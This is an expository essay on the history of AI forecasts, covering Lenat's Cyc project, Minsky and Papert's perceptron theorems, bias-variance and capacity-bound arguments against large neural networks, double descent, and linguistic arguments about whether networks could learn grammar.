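The program starts from a possible diagnosis, measles, and looks for a rule that ends in it. It finds rule 2, which requires a rash of type M. Rule 1 can establish that, so the program asks the user about spots and itching, and then about age. If the user describes a ten-year-old with reddish spots that do not itch, the program concludes that the patient has measles. Mycin, a medical system of the 1970s, worked backwards the same way, with many more rules.

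If the "patient" is a rusty ten-year-old car, the user can truthfully give the same answers, and the program will again diagnose measles. Lenat and Feigenbaum used this example to illustrate what they called brittleness, the tendency of expert systems to perform well within the limits of their knowledge and fail completely beyond them. A programmer could add a condition that the patient must be alive, but the system would still diagnose measles in a child with red paint on their face. People avoid such mistakes by using knowledge so obvious that no doctor would think to mention it.

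Many useful tasks are narrow enough for this not to matter much. Lenat and Feigenbaum estimated that 50 to 1,000 rules were often enough for adequate performance, and by 1987 companies were using expert systems in manufacturing, finance and many other fields. For unexpected situations, they proposed the breadth hypothesis, which states that intelligent performance often requires falling back on more general knowledge or drawing an analogy with a distant subject. For example, an engineer with an unfamiliar faulty circuit can use general knowledge of electronics, or think of the current as water and look for a leak. Lenat and Feigenbaum admitted they had less evidence for this hypothesis than for the knowledge principle.

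### The plan for Cyc

Lenat had already tried to build programs that learned on their own. One of them, AM, applied a few hundred rules of thumb to about 100 simple mathematical concepts. It produced many surprises, but AM and its successor, Eurisko, eventually stopped making interesting discoveries. Lenat concluded that the programs had started with too little knowledge, since a system learns new things by relating them to knowledge it already has. So he planned to enter a large body of knowledge by hand, let the system acquire more by reading, and finally have it do its own research.

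In *CYC*, Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) described a first stage in which staff would encode what an encyclopedia article stated, and then what its writer had assumed every reader knew. The first article they tried was about coke, a fuel used to extract metal from ore. It did not mention that the metal must be worth more than the coke and ore used to make it, so they had to enter this too. The team expected the work to become much easier after about 400 very different articles, because someone could then enter "tiger" by copying "lion" and changing the details. The average article in 1985 required dozens of new common-sense concepts, and the team guessed that this would fall to about 0.1 per article after a few thousand articles.

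Even simple sentences took work to enter in Cyc, because someone had to resolve ambiguities that a human reader hardly notices and then find a way to represent the intended meaning. The team found six possible meanings for the statement that grebes have small wings. The wings could be small compared with a metre stick, the wings of other water birds, or the rest of the grebe's body, for example. The intended meaning was that grebes have small wings for their body size, compared with other water birds.

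The ten-year forecast depended on an estimate of how much people know. Lenat and Feigenbaum put it at about a million frames, where a frame is a record of one concept and its properties. They cited three calculations:

- An encyclopedia has 30,000 articles, and 30 frames for each gives 900,000.
- A Japanese dictionary project counted 200,000 words, with one frame per word in each of a few languages.
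- Minsky assumed that people form four long-term memories an hour until adulthood, which over 200,000 hours gives 800,000.

They thought that 20 to 50 per cent of this knowledge would be enough. Estimates based on the brain's neurons and synapses were much larger, but they discounted these because nobody knew how the brain stores memories. The three calculations they preferred all counted items that one could list separately, such as words, so the agreement among them was weaker support than it seemed. If much of common sense does not come in such items, all three would be too low.

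### Forecasts and results

The target date moved later as the project went on. In 1991 Paul Wallich reported in *Scientific American* that Lenat expected Cyc to have about 10 million facts in 1994 or 1995, and from then on to learn more easily by reading than from its staff. In 1995, after his team had moved Cyc to a more expressive logical language, Lenat expected this within the next ten years. Liu gives the totals after 40 years in *Cyc*, an essay written after Lenat's death.

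| | Size | Labour | Learning mainly by reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 plan | 30,000 encyclopedia articles | About 150 person-years | No date |
| 1987 forecast | Under 1 million frames | About 200 person-years | After about a decade |
| 1991 forecast | About 10 million facts | Not stated | 1994 or 1995 |
| Result after 40 years | About 30 million rules | About 2,000 person-years | Never happened |

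The sizes are not all comparable, because a frame can contain many facts. But Cyc eventually held about three times as many statements as Lenat said in 1991 it would need. It also took ten times as much labour as the 1987 forecast and cost $200 million instead of $50 million.

Cyc did have practical uses. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes a project with the Cleveland Clinic in which doctors could type a question to find patients for clinical studies and see a chain of reasoning for each choice. Lenat said at the time that most of what remained to be added was specialist knowledge, which implies that he considered the common-sense part largely complete. It had not had the effect he predicted.

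Liu concludes that there is still no evidence that Cyc has general intelligence. Its known commercial uses resemble ordinary expert systems and database searches, and the company behind it never published results on standard public tests. Liu is a severe critic, and the company's secrecy makes any outside assessment uncertain. But if Cyc could teach itself by reading, the company would have had strong commercial reasons to demonstrate that ability.

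Lenat and Feigenbaum stated their confidence more carefully than the founders of AI had. They ranked their claims by how strongly they believed them and put the timetable last, writing only that there was "suggestive evidence" that meeting it might be possible. Erdem (2023), in *Douglas B. Lenat*, quotes Lenat as saying that people who get a 2–10 per cent chance of dramatically affecting how the world works should take it. That is a good reason to try an ambitious project even if it is unlikely to succeed.

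### Japan's Fifth Generation project

In 1982 the Japanese government began a ten-year project to build a "fifth generation" of computers. Its designers chose logic programming, in which a programmer states facts and rules and the computer derives the answers. They planned machines with many processors that would perform logical inferences very quickly, and hoped these would lead to computers that could converse, translate and give expert advice. American companies were alarmed enough to form the research consortium where Cyc began.

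The project built working parallel machines and trained many researchers, but by the time it ended in 1992, ordinary computers were much faster and cheaper. Its machines did not converse or translate as its planners had hoped, and few people outside the project wanted them. This result is consistent with one part of the knowledge principle, Lenat and Feigenbaum's argument that adding processors only divides search time by a constant, while knowledge can remove most of the search. But it also counts against the idea, common to both projects, that explicit facts and rules were the best route to intelligent machines.

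### Why Cyc did not start to learn

One explanation is that Cyc was still too small. Lenat and colleagues anticipated this in 1985, writing that if Cyc failed to improve other programs, it might not have passed "the knee of the curve". Nobody can refute this explanation, because learning might always begin at some larger size. But it also undermines the original plan, because if common sense requires a billion rules, people cannot enter them by hand. On Liu's figures, Cyc's staff added about 15,000 rules per person-year, so a billion would take them roughly 67,000 person-years.

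Drew McDermott, a Yale computer scientist who had worked on the logical approach, gave a different explanation in "A Critique of Pure Reason" (1987). He objected to the plan of first writing down what people know as logical axioms and later working out how programs would use them. The plan makes sense if most thinking is deduction, in which true premises guarantee a true conclusion, but McDermott argued that little everyday reasoning is deductive. Someone who works out why a car won't start, or plans a journey, usually reaches a conclusion that is only plausible. He argued that researchers could not specify the knowledge separately from the programs that use it.

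In 1986, Drew McDermott and Steve Hanks published an example in which someone loads a gun, waits, and then shoots at a man called Fred. To conclude that Fred dies, a program must assume that the gun stayed loaded during the wait. Logicians had tried to capture this assumption with a rule that things stay as they are unless something changes them, and had programs choose the account with the fewest exceptions to the rule. The obvious account has one exception, which is that Fred stops being alive. But an account in which the gun somehow becomes unloaded during the wait and Fred survives also has only one, so the logic gives no reason to prefer the obvious account. Logicians later found repairs for this case, but people see the answer without them.

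McDermott's criticism applies only partly to Cyc. Lenat and Feigenbaum also distrusted attempts to reduce the world to neat axioms, and they allowed different parts of Cyc to contradict each other. But they had predicted that intelligent behaviour would need no sophisticated new way of controlling reasoning, because a standard procedure could apply whatever knowledge the system had. Cyc's general logical procedure turned out to be too slow, and its developers eventually wrote more than 1,100 specialised reasoning modules. This supports McDermott's view that a store of facts is of little use without programs designed to use them, but it leaves open whether anyone could have written enough of those programs.

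### Common sense from text

The knowledge principle may have been largely right, and the mistake may have been about how a machine can acquire knowledge. Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, wholeheartedly agrees with Lenat that useful AI needs a great deal of knowledge about the world, but treats how to encode it as a separate question. Wolfram considers Lenat's answer, to write statements of logic and derive conclusions from them, a very classic approach that Aristotle and Leibniz would have recognised.

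Large language models acquire much of this knowledge by training on text, and this can include facts that writers rarely state. For example, a network that has to predict what follows a description of a stone hitting a window will make smaller errors if its parameters somehow reflect the fact that glass breaks. The text doesn't have to state that fact, because it affects what people write about windows. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce these errors, and over an enormous amount of text the adjustments can capture much of what Lenat's staff were trying to extract one sentence at a time.

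Lenat and Feigenbaum's test sentences show the difference between Cyc and current language models. In "Mary saw a dog in the window. She wanted it", the word "it" means the dog. If the second sentence is "She smashed it", "it" means the window. The models get this right. The example was probably in their training data, but they also handle new sentences of the same kind. They still make mistakes, but they do far better than anyone has publicly shown Cyc to do.

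Hand-entered knowledge was mistakenly assumed to be necessary in large amounts before a system could learn much from text. In 1985 Lenat and colleagues reasonably said that the AI of the day could extract practically nothing from a raw encyclopedia. They concluded that AI needed more knowledge, and did not expect a better learning method and far more computation to remove the obstacle. In 1987 Lenat and Feigenbaum included "If only our neural net were big enough" in a list of wishes that they did not expect to come true. Lenat (1995) still described language understanding and machine learning as "free-lunch tactics" that Cyc had avoided. That label was inaccurate, because training a large language model requires enormous amounts of computation and text that people have already written.

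### Lenat's last proposal

Shortly before he died, Lenat wrote a reply with Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of language models. *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (2023) argued that language models are fluent but unreliable, because they make up facts and cannot dependably show how they reached an answer. Cyc can list the statements and inferences behind a conclusion, so a person can check each one. Lenat and Marcus proposed using Cyc to catch a language model's false claims and derive consequences the model had missed, and using the model to translate between English and Cyc's logical language and suggest new rules.

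Combining Cyc with a language model, as Lenat and Marcus proposed, addresses a real weakness of language models, and being able to trace an answer to its premises is valuable in medicine or law. But the combination would still depend on the language model to translate correctly. If it chose the wrong meaning of "grebes have small wings", Cyc could reason perfectly and still give a wrong answer. Developers have since made language models more reliable by connecting them to programs that run code or check mathematical proofs. These tools work in areas with exact rules and do not need a hand-built store of common sense. Lenat and Marcus argued for adding Cyc but reported no experiment showing that it would make a language model more reliable. Their proposal also used a neural network for reading, which Lenat had once expected Cyc to do for itself.

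## Did mathematics show that neural networks could not scale?

Other researchers shared Lenat and Feigenbaum's doubt that a neural network might only need to be bigger, but for mathematical reasons. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and his MIT colleague Seymour Papert proved that a simple kind of network cannot perform certain tasks, and they suspected that networks with more layers would be little better. Statisticians later worked out when success on training examples guarantees success on new cases, and many people concluded that a network with more parameters than examples would fail on anything new. Both sets of theorems were correct, but the forecasts also depended on unproved assumptions.

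### Four inequalities

Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at Cornell University, introduced the perceptron in the late 1950s. It decides whether a picture has some property by adding up evidence from many small tests. In Minsky and Papert (1969), in *Perceptrons*, a picture X is a set of black points on a grid. Each test φ gives 1 or 0, for instance 1 if two particular points are both black. The perceptron multiplies each result by a weight α, adds up the products, and answers "yes" if the total exceeds a threshold θ:

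α₁φ₁(X) + α₂φ₂(X) + … + αₙφₙ(X) > θ

Training changes the weights and the threshold, but not the tests. Rosenblatt's group had a theorem guaranteeing that a simple training procedure will eventually find weights that give the right answers, if any exist.

For some tasks no such setting exists. The smallest example is exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is on. Suppose a single unit looks at each input separately, with weights w₁ and w₂. To compute exclusive-or it would have to satisfy four conditions:

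1. With both inputs off, the answer is no, so 0 ≤ θ.
2. With only the first input on, the answer is yes, so w₁ > θ.
3. With only the second input on, the answer is yes, so w₂ > θ.
4. With both inputs on, the answer is no, so w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ.

Adding conditions 2 and 3 gives w₁ + w₂ > 2θ. Since θ is not negative, 2θ is at least as large as θ, so w₁ + w₂ > θ. This contradicts condition 4, so no choice of weights will work, however long the training lasts.

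### Parity and connectedness

The unit fails at exclusive-or because each of its tests looks at only one input. A test that looked at both would solve the problem. Minsky and Papert therefore classified tasks by their order, which is the smallest number k such that a perceptron can do the task with tests that each look at no more than k points. Exclusive-or has order 2. Deciding whether a figure is convex has order 3. A figure is convex unless it contains two points with a gap on the line between them, so a perceptron can check every set of three points separately.

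Parity, which asks whether the number of black points is odd, is much harder. *Minsky and Papert's Analysis*, a university course text, gives the theorem that parity on n points has order n, so at least one test must depend on every point in the picture. In outline, the proof averages the weights over all rearrangements of the points. This works because parity depends only on how many points are black, and it turns the total into a polynomial in that number. If no test depends on more than k points, the polynomial has degree at most k. The right answer changes every time one more point turns black, so the polynomial has to cross the threshold n times. A polynomial of degree k can cross it at most k times, so k must be at least n.

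A perceptron whose tests each cover only a small area cannot reliably tell whether a figure is connected, meaning all in one piece. Minsky and Papert considered a long, disconnected figure that could be connected by a certain change at the left end or by another at the right end, but that stays disconnected if both changes are made. No test covers both ends, so each change adds the same amount to the perceptron's total whether or not the other is made. As in the exclusive-or contradiction, either amount alone pushes the total over the threshold, so both together must too, and the perceptron wrongly answers "connected".

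Minsky and Papert extended the result to tests that look at a limited number of points anywhere in the picture. On a grid of 100 by 100 points whose opposite edges join up, a perceptron that detects whether a figure is connected needs tests that each look at many hundreds of points. An ordinary program can do this easily by starting at one black point and tracing everything attached to it.

These results also weakened the guarantee about training. Minsky and Papert pointed out that trying every setting of the weights would also eventually find a correct one, so the important question was how long training took. For some geometric tasks, the time grew faster than exponentially with the size of the grid. They were not against machines that learn, but they believed that learning at a useful speed "presupposes some significant prior structure", such as tests chosen to suit the task.

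### The judgement about more layers

A network with one more layer can compute exclusive-or. Suppose an extra unit h switches on only when both inputs are on, and the output unit switches on when x₁ + x₂ − 2h > 0.5. The sum is 1 when exactly one input is on and 0 otherwise. Researchers in the 1960s knew that such networks were more powerful, but they had no good method for training them, because it was unclear how to use an error in the final output to adjust a unit in the middle.

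Minsky and Papert wrote very little about multilayer networks. Olazaran (1991), in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, quotes the crucial passage, in which they describe their "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile". They called confirming or rejecting this judgement an important research problem, and said that someone might discover a powerful theorem about learning in such networks. They presented the forecast as an intuition, but it appeared near the end of a book of proofs.

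They did have some evidence. By their account, perhaps a hundred groups had experimented with perceptrons and similar machines, with generally disappointing results. The machines could solve very simple problems but got rapidly worse as the problems got harder, and making them larger or running them longer seldom helped much. The General Problem Solver had disappointed its inventors in a similar way. But most of this experience came from machines whose middle layers did not learn, so it was weak evidence about the kind that could learn in those layers.

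Rosenblatt's colleague David Block complained in a 1970 review that the book mistook what perceptron researchers regarded as "a temporary handhold" for the final structure. Bernard Widrow, who built neural networks at Stanford, told Olazaran that the mathematics was good but that his group had already gone far beyond the machines it described. Neither man could point to a reliable way of training several layers in 1970, so they could offer only a rival intuition.

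### What backpropagation changed

David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made such a method, called backpropagation, widely known in 1986, although others had worked out versions of it earlier. A perceptron's unit switches abruptly from 0 to 1, so a tiny change to a weight usually has no effect on the answer and doesn't show which way to adjust the weight. The new networks used units whose output rises smoothly. Backpropagation uses the chain rule of calculus to calculate how the error depends on the last layer, uses that result to calculate how it depends on the layer before, and so on back to the input. This shows how to adjust every parameter, including those in the middle layers.

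With backpropagation, a network can learn the middle layer that exclusive-or needs and, more generally, its own tests instead of relying on ones chosen in advance. This removed the assumption behind the pessimistic forecast, but every theorem in the book still held. Minsky and Papert thought someone might find a powerful theorem about learning, but no one did. Backpropagation is not guaranteed in general to find a good setting, and it succeeded because it worked well in practice.

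In 1988 Minsky and Papert reissued *Perceptrons* with a new prologue and epilogue. They argued that little of significance had changed since 1969, and warned that success with small networks did not show how backpropagation would cope with large problems. They had made the same complaint in 1969 about experiments that ignored "limiting factors that will assert themselves" once a small model grew to a usable size. The warning was reasonable, because the experiments of the 1980s were small and many earlier methods had failed on larger problems, but it was wrong as a forecast, since developers now use backpropagation to train networks with hundreds of billions of parameters. Some of the original difficulties persist. For example, parity over many inputs is still hard to learn by small adjustments to the weights, though few practical tasks resemble it.

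### Did the book end the funding?

Olazaran's interviews and letters suggest that most of the main groups had left neural network research before *Perceptrons* appeared. Widrow had turned to signal processing for antennas and telephone systems. A group at the Stanford Research Institute stopped when its money ran out in 1966 and took up robotics using symbolic methods. In the simpler popular account, the book killed neural network research for more than a decade. Papert (1988) wrote that this standard history gives him a part in a romantic story with the resonance of a fairy tale.

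Rosenblatt carried on, but he was already short of money. His main supporter, the US Office of Naval Research, made grants of about $40,000 to $50,000. The Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency could give millions, but it preferred symbolic AI. Marvin Denicoff, who worked at the naval office, told Olazaran he knew "for a fact" that Rosenblatt had already failed to attract more money well before the book came out. From 1970 a new law also required military research to have direct military relevance. Rosenblatt died in a boating accident in 1971.

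Minsky and Papert may still deserve some of the blame despite the dates, because many of their arguments were circulating by the mid-1960s and had already damaged the field's reputation. They also admitted that they wanted to keep money and effort out of work they considered misleading. But more money might not have achieved much. Marshall Yovits, who had funded Rosenblatt at the naval office, thought a large machine would have been pointless with the hardware of the time.

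Olazaran (1996), in *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, argues that people came to read *Perceptrons* as a refutation of all neural networks because symbolic AI was becoming established and needed to justify itself. Newell and Simon had cited the lack of a competing theory in favour of symbol systems, and Olazaran attributes that lack partly to the outcome of the perceptron dispute. He assumes that evidence alone never settles a scientific controversy, which makes him likely to reach such a conclusion. But even without that assumption, it is clear that the theorems covered only networks with a single trainable layer and that people treated them as covering other neural networks too.

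### Bias and variance

Once backpropagation could train networks with several layers, critics asked whether what the networks learned would carry over to new cases. Statisticians had a well-developed way of thinking about this. Suppose one trains the same kind of system many times, each time on a different random sample of examples, and looks at its predictions for one new case. Bias is the difference between the average prediction and the right answer. Variance measures how widely the predictions scatter around their own average. Leaving aside noise in the data that nobody could predict, the average squared error is

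error = bias² + variance

Suppose the right answer is 10. A flexible system trained on four different samples predicts 6, 8, 14 and 16. The average is 11, so the squared bias is 1, but the variance is 17 and the error is 18. A rigid system predicts 6, 7, 7 and 8. Its average is 7, so its squared bias is 9, but its variance is only 0.5 and its error is 9.5. The rigid system's predictions are all too low, but it still does better because the flexible system's predictions depend too much on which examples were in the sample. The flexible system is overfitting, which means it treats accidents of the sample as real patterns.

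*Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma* (Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat, 1992) applied this reasoning to networks trained by backpropagation. It classed these networks with statistical methods that make few assumptions and rely on the data instead. Such methods will find the right answer given unlimited examples, but they have many parameters to estimate, so their variance is high and they may need a "prohibitively large" training set. Faster or more parallel computers would not help, because they would not supply more examples. A simpler model would reduce the variance, but for a task such as vision nobody knew which simple model was correct.

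They accepted that flexible methods could be useful on easier problems. At General Motors, a program had built decision trees from 470 examples, each with 80 measurements, and found settings that cut scrap from a new casting process by over 75 per cent. But they thought perception was different, because new images are seldom close to any image in the training set. They concluded that current networks were "largely inadequate" for difficult problems in perception and learning, and that learning complex tasks was "essentially impossible" unless people first built carefully designed biases into the machine. Minsky and Papert had expressed much the same view in their 1969 remark about prior structure.

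The decomposition into bias and variance is true by algebra, but it does not imply that variance must keep rising as a network gets larger, or that nobody will ever collect enough examples. Geman and colleagues set no exact limit on size, but many practitioners had a rule of thumb that a model should have fewer parameters than training examples. There was already some evidence against this rule in the 1990s, when a network with 364 times as many parameters as training examples generalised better than smaller networks in a face-recognition experiment.

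### Capacity bounds

A second line of theory, which Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis founded around 1970, gives guarantees. The simplest version concerns a system that chooses one rule from a list of N possible rules, using n examples drawn at random from the same source as the future cases. With probability at least 1 − δ, every rule on the list satisfies

true error ≤ training error + √[(ln N + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

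The true error is the proportion of new cases that the rule gets wrong. With 1,000 rules, 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the last term is about 0.022. A rule that gets 3 per cent of the training examples wrong will therefore almost certainly get no more than about 5.2 per cent of new cases wrong. The guarantee gets weaker as the list of rules gets longer, because a longer list is more likely to contain a rule that fits the examples by luck.

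For a neural network with 1.6 million parameters, each taking up 32 bits of memory, the list contains 2 to the power of 51.2 million possible settings. With 50,000 training examples, the last term of the bound comes to about 18.8, or 1,880 percentage points. An error rate cannot exceed 100 per cent, so the bound is uninformative.

Many systems have infinitely many possible rules, so Vapnik and Chervonenkis replaced the number of rules with a measure of capacity, the largest number of points that the system can separate into two groups in every possible way. Straight lines on a plane have a capacity of 3. They fail with four points partly because of exclusive-or, where the points are the corners of a square and no line separates one diagonal pair from the other. Capacity need not match the number of parameters. The family of curves sin(αx) has only one parameter, but its capacity is infinite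 because the curve can oscillate arbitrarily fast if α is large enough. For neural networks, though, capacity generally increases with the number of weights.

*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) explains that, by the central theorem, a system has a guarantee that holds for every possible source of data if and only if its capacity is finite, and that the guarantee is stronger when capacity is lower. The theorem does not imply that a system without a useful guarantee will generalise badly. Such a system might do very well on the kinds of data that actually occur and badly on others that never do. But people commonly read the lack of a guarantee as a prediction of failure, and a standard statistics textbook warned that a model with no training error will "typically generalize poorly".

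### The fear of getting stuck

Some researchers also worried that training would not even find a good fit to the examples. Training by backpropagation is like walking downhill in fog on a landscape where height represents error and each parameter is a direction in which one can move. The walker might stop in a shallow hollow, called a local minimum, without reaching the deep valleys. Such hollows exist, and nobody had proved whether large networks would avoid them or get stuck. But the analogy is misleading because a landscape has only two horizontal directions. A network with a million parameters stops in a hollow only if all million directions, and every combination of them, lead up.

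Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, describes the supposed abundance of separate hollows in the error landscape as historically one of the most common objections to deep learning, the training of networks with many layers. In 2018 several groups trained the same network twice from different starting points and found simple curves connecting the two results, along which the training error stayed close to zero. The two results were therefore not separated by a ridge, as the objection assumed. The networks along a curve were not copies of each other, since they gave different answers on new cases. These findings removed the main reason to expect large networks to get stuck during training, though they don't prove that this can never happen, and small networks sometimes do get stuck.

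### Networks that memorise random labels

By 2016 large networks were the best systems for recognising images, and many had far more parameters than training examples. One could still defend the usual reading of the theory by supposing that training reaches only a small set of simple functions among those a network could represent. The network's effective capacity would then be low, and its success would be unsurprising.

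Zhang and colleagues (2016) tested this idea in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They used CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes such as cats, ships and lorries, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. They replaced every training label with a random one, so a ship might be labelled "cat", and trained the networks with the same settings as before. The labels no longer had any relation to the images, but the networks still fitted them perfectly. On the test images they were wrong about 90 per cent of the time, the same as random guessing.

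One of these networks, with about 1.6 million parameters, also fitted the training set perfectly when trained on the real labels, and it classified about 89 per cent of the test images correctly. When the researchers removed the usual safeguards against overfitting, such as a penalty on large weights, accuracy fell only to about 86 per cent. When they gave random labels to only some of the images, performance worsened gradually as the proportion rose.

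The random-label experiment rules out low effective capacity as the explanation for why these networks generalise. If training could reach only simple rules, it would have failed to fit random labels. The same procedure could memorise 50,000 random labels, but with the correct labels it produced a network that worked on new images. The experiment also counts against the worry about local minima, because training error reached zero even when the labels had no pattern to learn.

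Noisy data give another reason why the ordinary guarantees cannot explain such cases. If 10 per cent of all labels are wrong at random, in training and in future cases alike, no rule can have a true error below 10 per cent. A network that fits its training set perfectly has a training error of zero, so the gap between the two errors is at least 10 points however many examples there are. No correct theorem can therefore guarantee that the gap will shrink to zero, even though the network may be nearly as accurate as any rule could be.

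### Double descent

In the textbook picture, a model's error on new cases follows a U-shaped curve as the model grows. The error first falls because the model captures more of the real pattern, then rises because the model starts to fit noise. *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (Belkin, Hsu and colleagues, 2018) extended the curve past the point where the model fits its training data perfectly. The error peaked near that point and then fell again, often below its earlier minimum. The paper called the whole pattern double descent.

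In one experiment they trained networks with a single middle layer on 4,000 images of handwritten digits. Each image had ten outputs, so the network had 40,000 numbers to match, and the peak came at about 40,000 parameters, or roughly 50 units in the middle layer. Someone who stopped increasing the size there would have concluded that larger networks overfit. They also found the pattern with other methods, including random forests, which combine many decision trees.

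A very small case shows how extra parameters can help. Suppose a model has one parameter, w, and one training example, which gives the equation 0.1w = 1. The only solution is w = 10, so the model predicts 10 for a new case whose input is 1. With a second parameter, the equation becomes 0.1w₁ + w₂ = 1, which has infinitely many solutions. For equations like this, the usual training procedure finds the solution with the smallest parameters if it starts from zero. Here that is w₁ ≈ 0.10 and w₂ ≈ 0.99, so the model predicts about 1.09 for a new case with both inputs equal to 1. Near the peak, a model has just enough parameters to fit all its data, and it often does so by giving some of them extreme values. A model with more parameters can fit the same data with smaller values. This helps only if the solution with smaller values is closer to the truth, which depends on the task.

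*A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (Loog et al., 2020) shows that the pattern was not new, citing related work from as early as 1989, much of it by physicists. Evidence against the simple U-shaped curve therefore existed three years before Geman and colleagues published their paper, but few neural network researchers seem to have recognized what it implied. Researchers also disagree about how to measure a model's size. A 2023 study by Alicia Curth and colleagues found that for several of the methods other than neural networks, the second descent disappears if size is measured by the number of parameters a model effectively uses. The study did not address deep learning.

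### Did the theorems fail?

Zhang and colleagues called for "rethinking generalization" in the title of their paper, but Wilson argues that this was never necessary. He fits a polynomial with powers of x up to x¹⁵⁰, using a penalty that grows with the power. If the data lie on a straight line, the model learns a straight line, because that fits the data with the smallest penalty. If the data are pure noise, it uses the high powers to fit them perfectly. This simple model reproduces the behaviour that seemed so strange in neural networks. Wilson calls this a soft inductive bias, meaning that the system can represent almost anything but favours simple solutions when they fit.

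He also argues that a theorem for this situation has existed for decades. Before seeing the data, one gives each possible rule h a weight P(h), with the weights adding up to no more than 1, and then replaces ln N in the earlier bound with ln(1/P(h)). The guarantee then depends on the weight of the rule that training finds rather than on the number of rules it could have found. If rules with short descriptions get the most weight, one can calculate the guarantee from the size of the compressed network.

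For instance, if a network trained on 50,000 images can be compressed to 10,000 bits, its true error is at most about 26 percentage points above its training error. A network that has memorised random labels cannot be compressed that far, because 50,000 random choices among ten classes contain about 166,000 bits. The bound for that network is above 100 points, so it correctly gives no guarantee. Wilson cites a 2022 result that used a more refined version of this method to show, with at least 95 per cent confidence, that a network with millions of parameters had an error of no more than 16.6 per cent on CIFAR-10.

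This argument defends the mathematics well, but it is less useful for defending the people who made forecasts, and it would not have given anyone in 1992 a reason to expect success. Researchers have to train and compress a network before they can calculate the bound, and they first obtained meaningful bounds of this kind for modern networks in 2017. Wilson himself calls it an open question why larger networks seem to have a stronger preference for simple solutions.

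Geman and colleagues were partly right. They said that learning needs a bias, and both Wilson's argument and the random-label experiment support this. The image-recognition networks that succeeded in 2012 also had a designed bias, since they applied the same small pattern detectors to every part of the picture. But Geman and colleagues were wrong that people would have to keep designing such biases carefully. Developers later moved to transformers, a more general kind of network that they now use for text, images and much else. Wilson reports that, surprisingly, image transformers can treat a shifted picture more consistently after training than networks built for that purpose. Training sets also grew far larger than any available in 1992.

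Researchers have not settled whether anyone has explained why large networks generalise. Sterkenburg and colleagues object to explanations that appeal to the simplicity of the solution a network finds. The classical theorem concerns the capacity of a whole class of rules, while the simplicity of a single rule depends on the language used to describe it, because a description that is short in one language can be long in another. They know of no theorem that connects the simplicity of individual rules to success on new cases, and they think that appeals to "simplicity" rely on an unstated assumption about the world.

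Wilson's theorem does not fully answer them, because it holds for any weights fixed in advance. If someone gave the most weight to bizarre rules, and training happened to find a bizarre rule that fitted the data, the guarantee would be just as good. The theorem therefore does not explain why networks trained on real photographs and text end up with solutions that are short in the languages people normally choose. Wilson's explanation is that both neural networks and the data people care about favour short descriptions. This is plausible and has some experimental support, but it is an empirical claim that neither the capacity theorems nor the newer bounds can establish.

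## Did theories of language rule out learning by neural networks?

The linguist Noam Chomsky argued that children could not learn grammar from the sentences they hear unless they were born knowing something about it. In 1988 the psychologist Steven Pinker and the linguist Alan Prince criticised a network that had learned English past tenses. The same year the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that networks could not explain why people who understand one sentence also understand others made by rearranging its parts. These arguments were mainly about human minds, but they encouraged pessimistic forecasts about machines. Some of those forecasts were wrong, since large language models now write grammatical prose in many languages.

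### The poverty of the stimulus

To turn "The dog is hungry" into a question, an English speaker moves "is" to the front. A child who hears such pairs could infer that the first "is" moves, or that the "is" of the main clause does. For "The dog that is barking is hungry", the first rule produces the incorrect "Is the dog that barking is hungry?", while the second produces the correct "Is the dog that is barking hungry?" In a 1987 experiment, children aged three to five made other mistakes with questions like this, but not the one the first rule produces.

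In 1980 Chomsky named his argument the poverty of the stimulus. Applied to these questions, it has four steps:

1. Children reliably learn the rule about the main clause, which depends on how words group into phrases.
2. Most of the sentences they hear also fit the rule about the first "is", and adults seldom correct their grammar.
3. A learner with no prior preference would often settle on the wrong rule.
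4. Children must therefore be born with a preference for rules about phrases, as part of an innate knowledge of language that Chomsky called universal grammar.

The first three steps show that a learner needs some bias, as Geman and colleagues also said about vision. The fourth step assumes that this bias must be specific to language. A general preference for compact descriptions might be enough, because many other kinds of sentence show that words group into phrases.

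The argument suggests that a general-purpose learning machine with no built-in grammar will not learn rules about phrases from sentences alone. Chomsky could fairly object that step 2 concerns what a child hears, and so does not cover a machine trained on a large part of the internet. But he had also made a claim that did not depend on the amount of text. In *Syntactic Structures* (1957) he pointed out that "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" and the same words in reverse order had probably never occurred in English. He argued that any statistical model would therefore treat both as equally remote from English, although only the first is grammatical. In 2000 the computer scientist Fernando Pereira tested this claim with a simple model that sorted words into classes by their neighbours in newspaper text. The model gave the first sentence about 200,000 times the probability of the second.

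Chomsky assumed that a statistical model can only count sequences that appear in its training data. In *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) reply to critics of their work on language models and find much the same assumption in recent objections. They compare it to concluding that people can represent only patterns of sound because people learn language from sound.

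### What Gold's theorem assumes

Some defenders of innate grammar also cited a theorem that E. Mark Gold published in 1967. In Gold's model, a learner receives the sentences of a language one at a time and guesses the language after each. The learner succeeds if, after finitely many wrong guesses, it settles permanently on the right language. It must do this for every language in a given class, whatever order the sentences come in.

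Suppose the first language in a class contains only the sentence "ha", the second contains "ha" and "ha ha", the third adds "ha ha ha", and so on. The class also includes an infinite language that contains every such string. A teacher repeats "ha" until the learner guesses the first language, then presents "ha ha" until it guesses the second, and continues in this way. If the learner ever stops moving on, it fails to learn one of the finite languages. If it always moves on, it will eventually receive every sentence of the infinite language without ever settling on it. So no learner can succeed on the whole class. The same is true of any class that contains all finite languages and at least one infinite one, as most of the classes of grammar that linguists had studied mathematically do.

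This proof depends on strong assumptions: nobody tells the learner that a string is not a sentence, the teacher may choose a deliberately misleading order, and the learner must get the language exactly right. Gold suggested that children might expect a narrower class of languages, receive corrections that nobody had noticed, or hear sentences in some restricted order. Only the first suggestion supports universal grammar.

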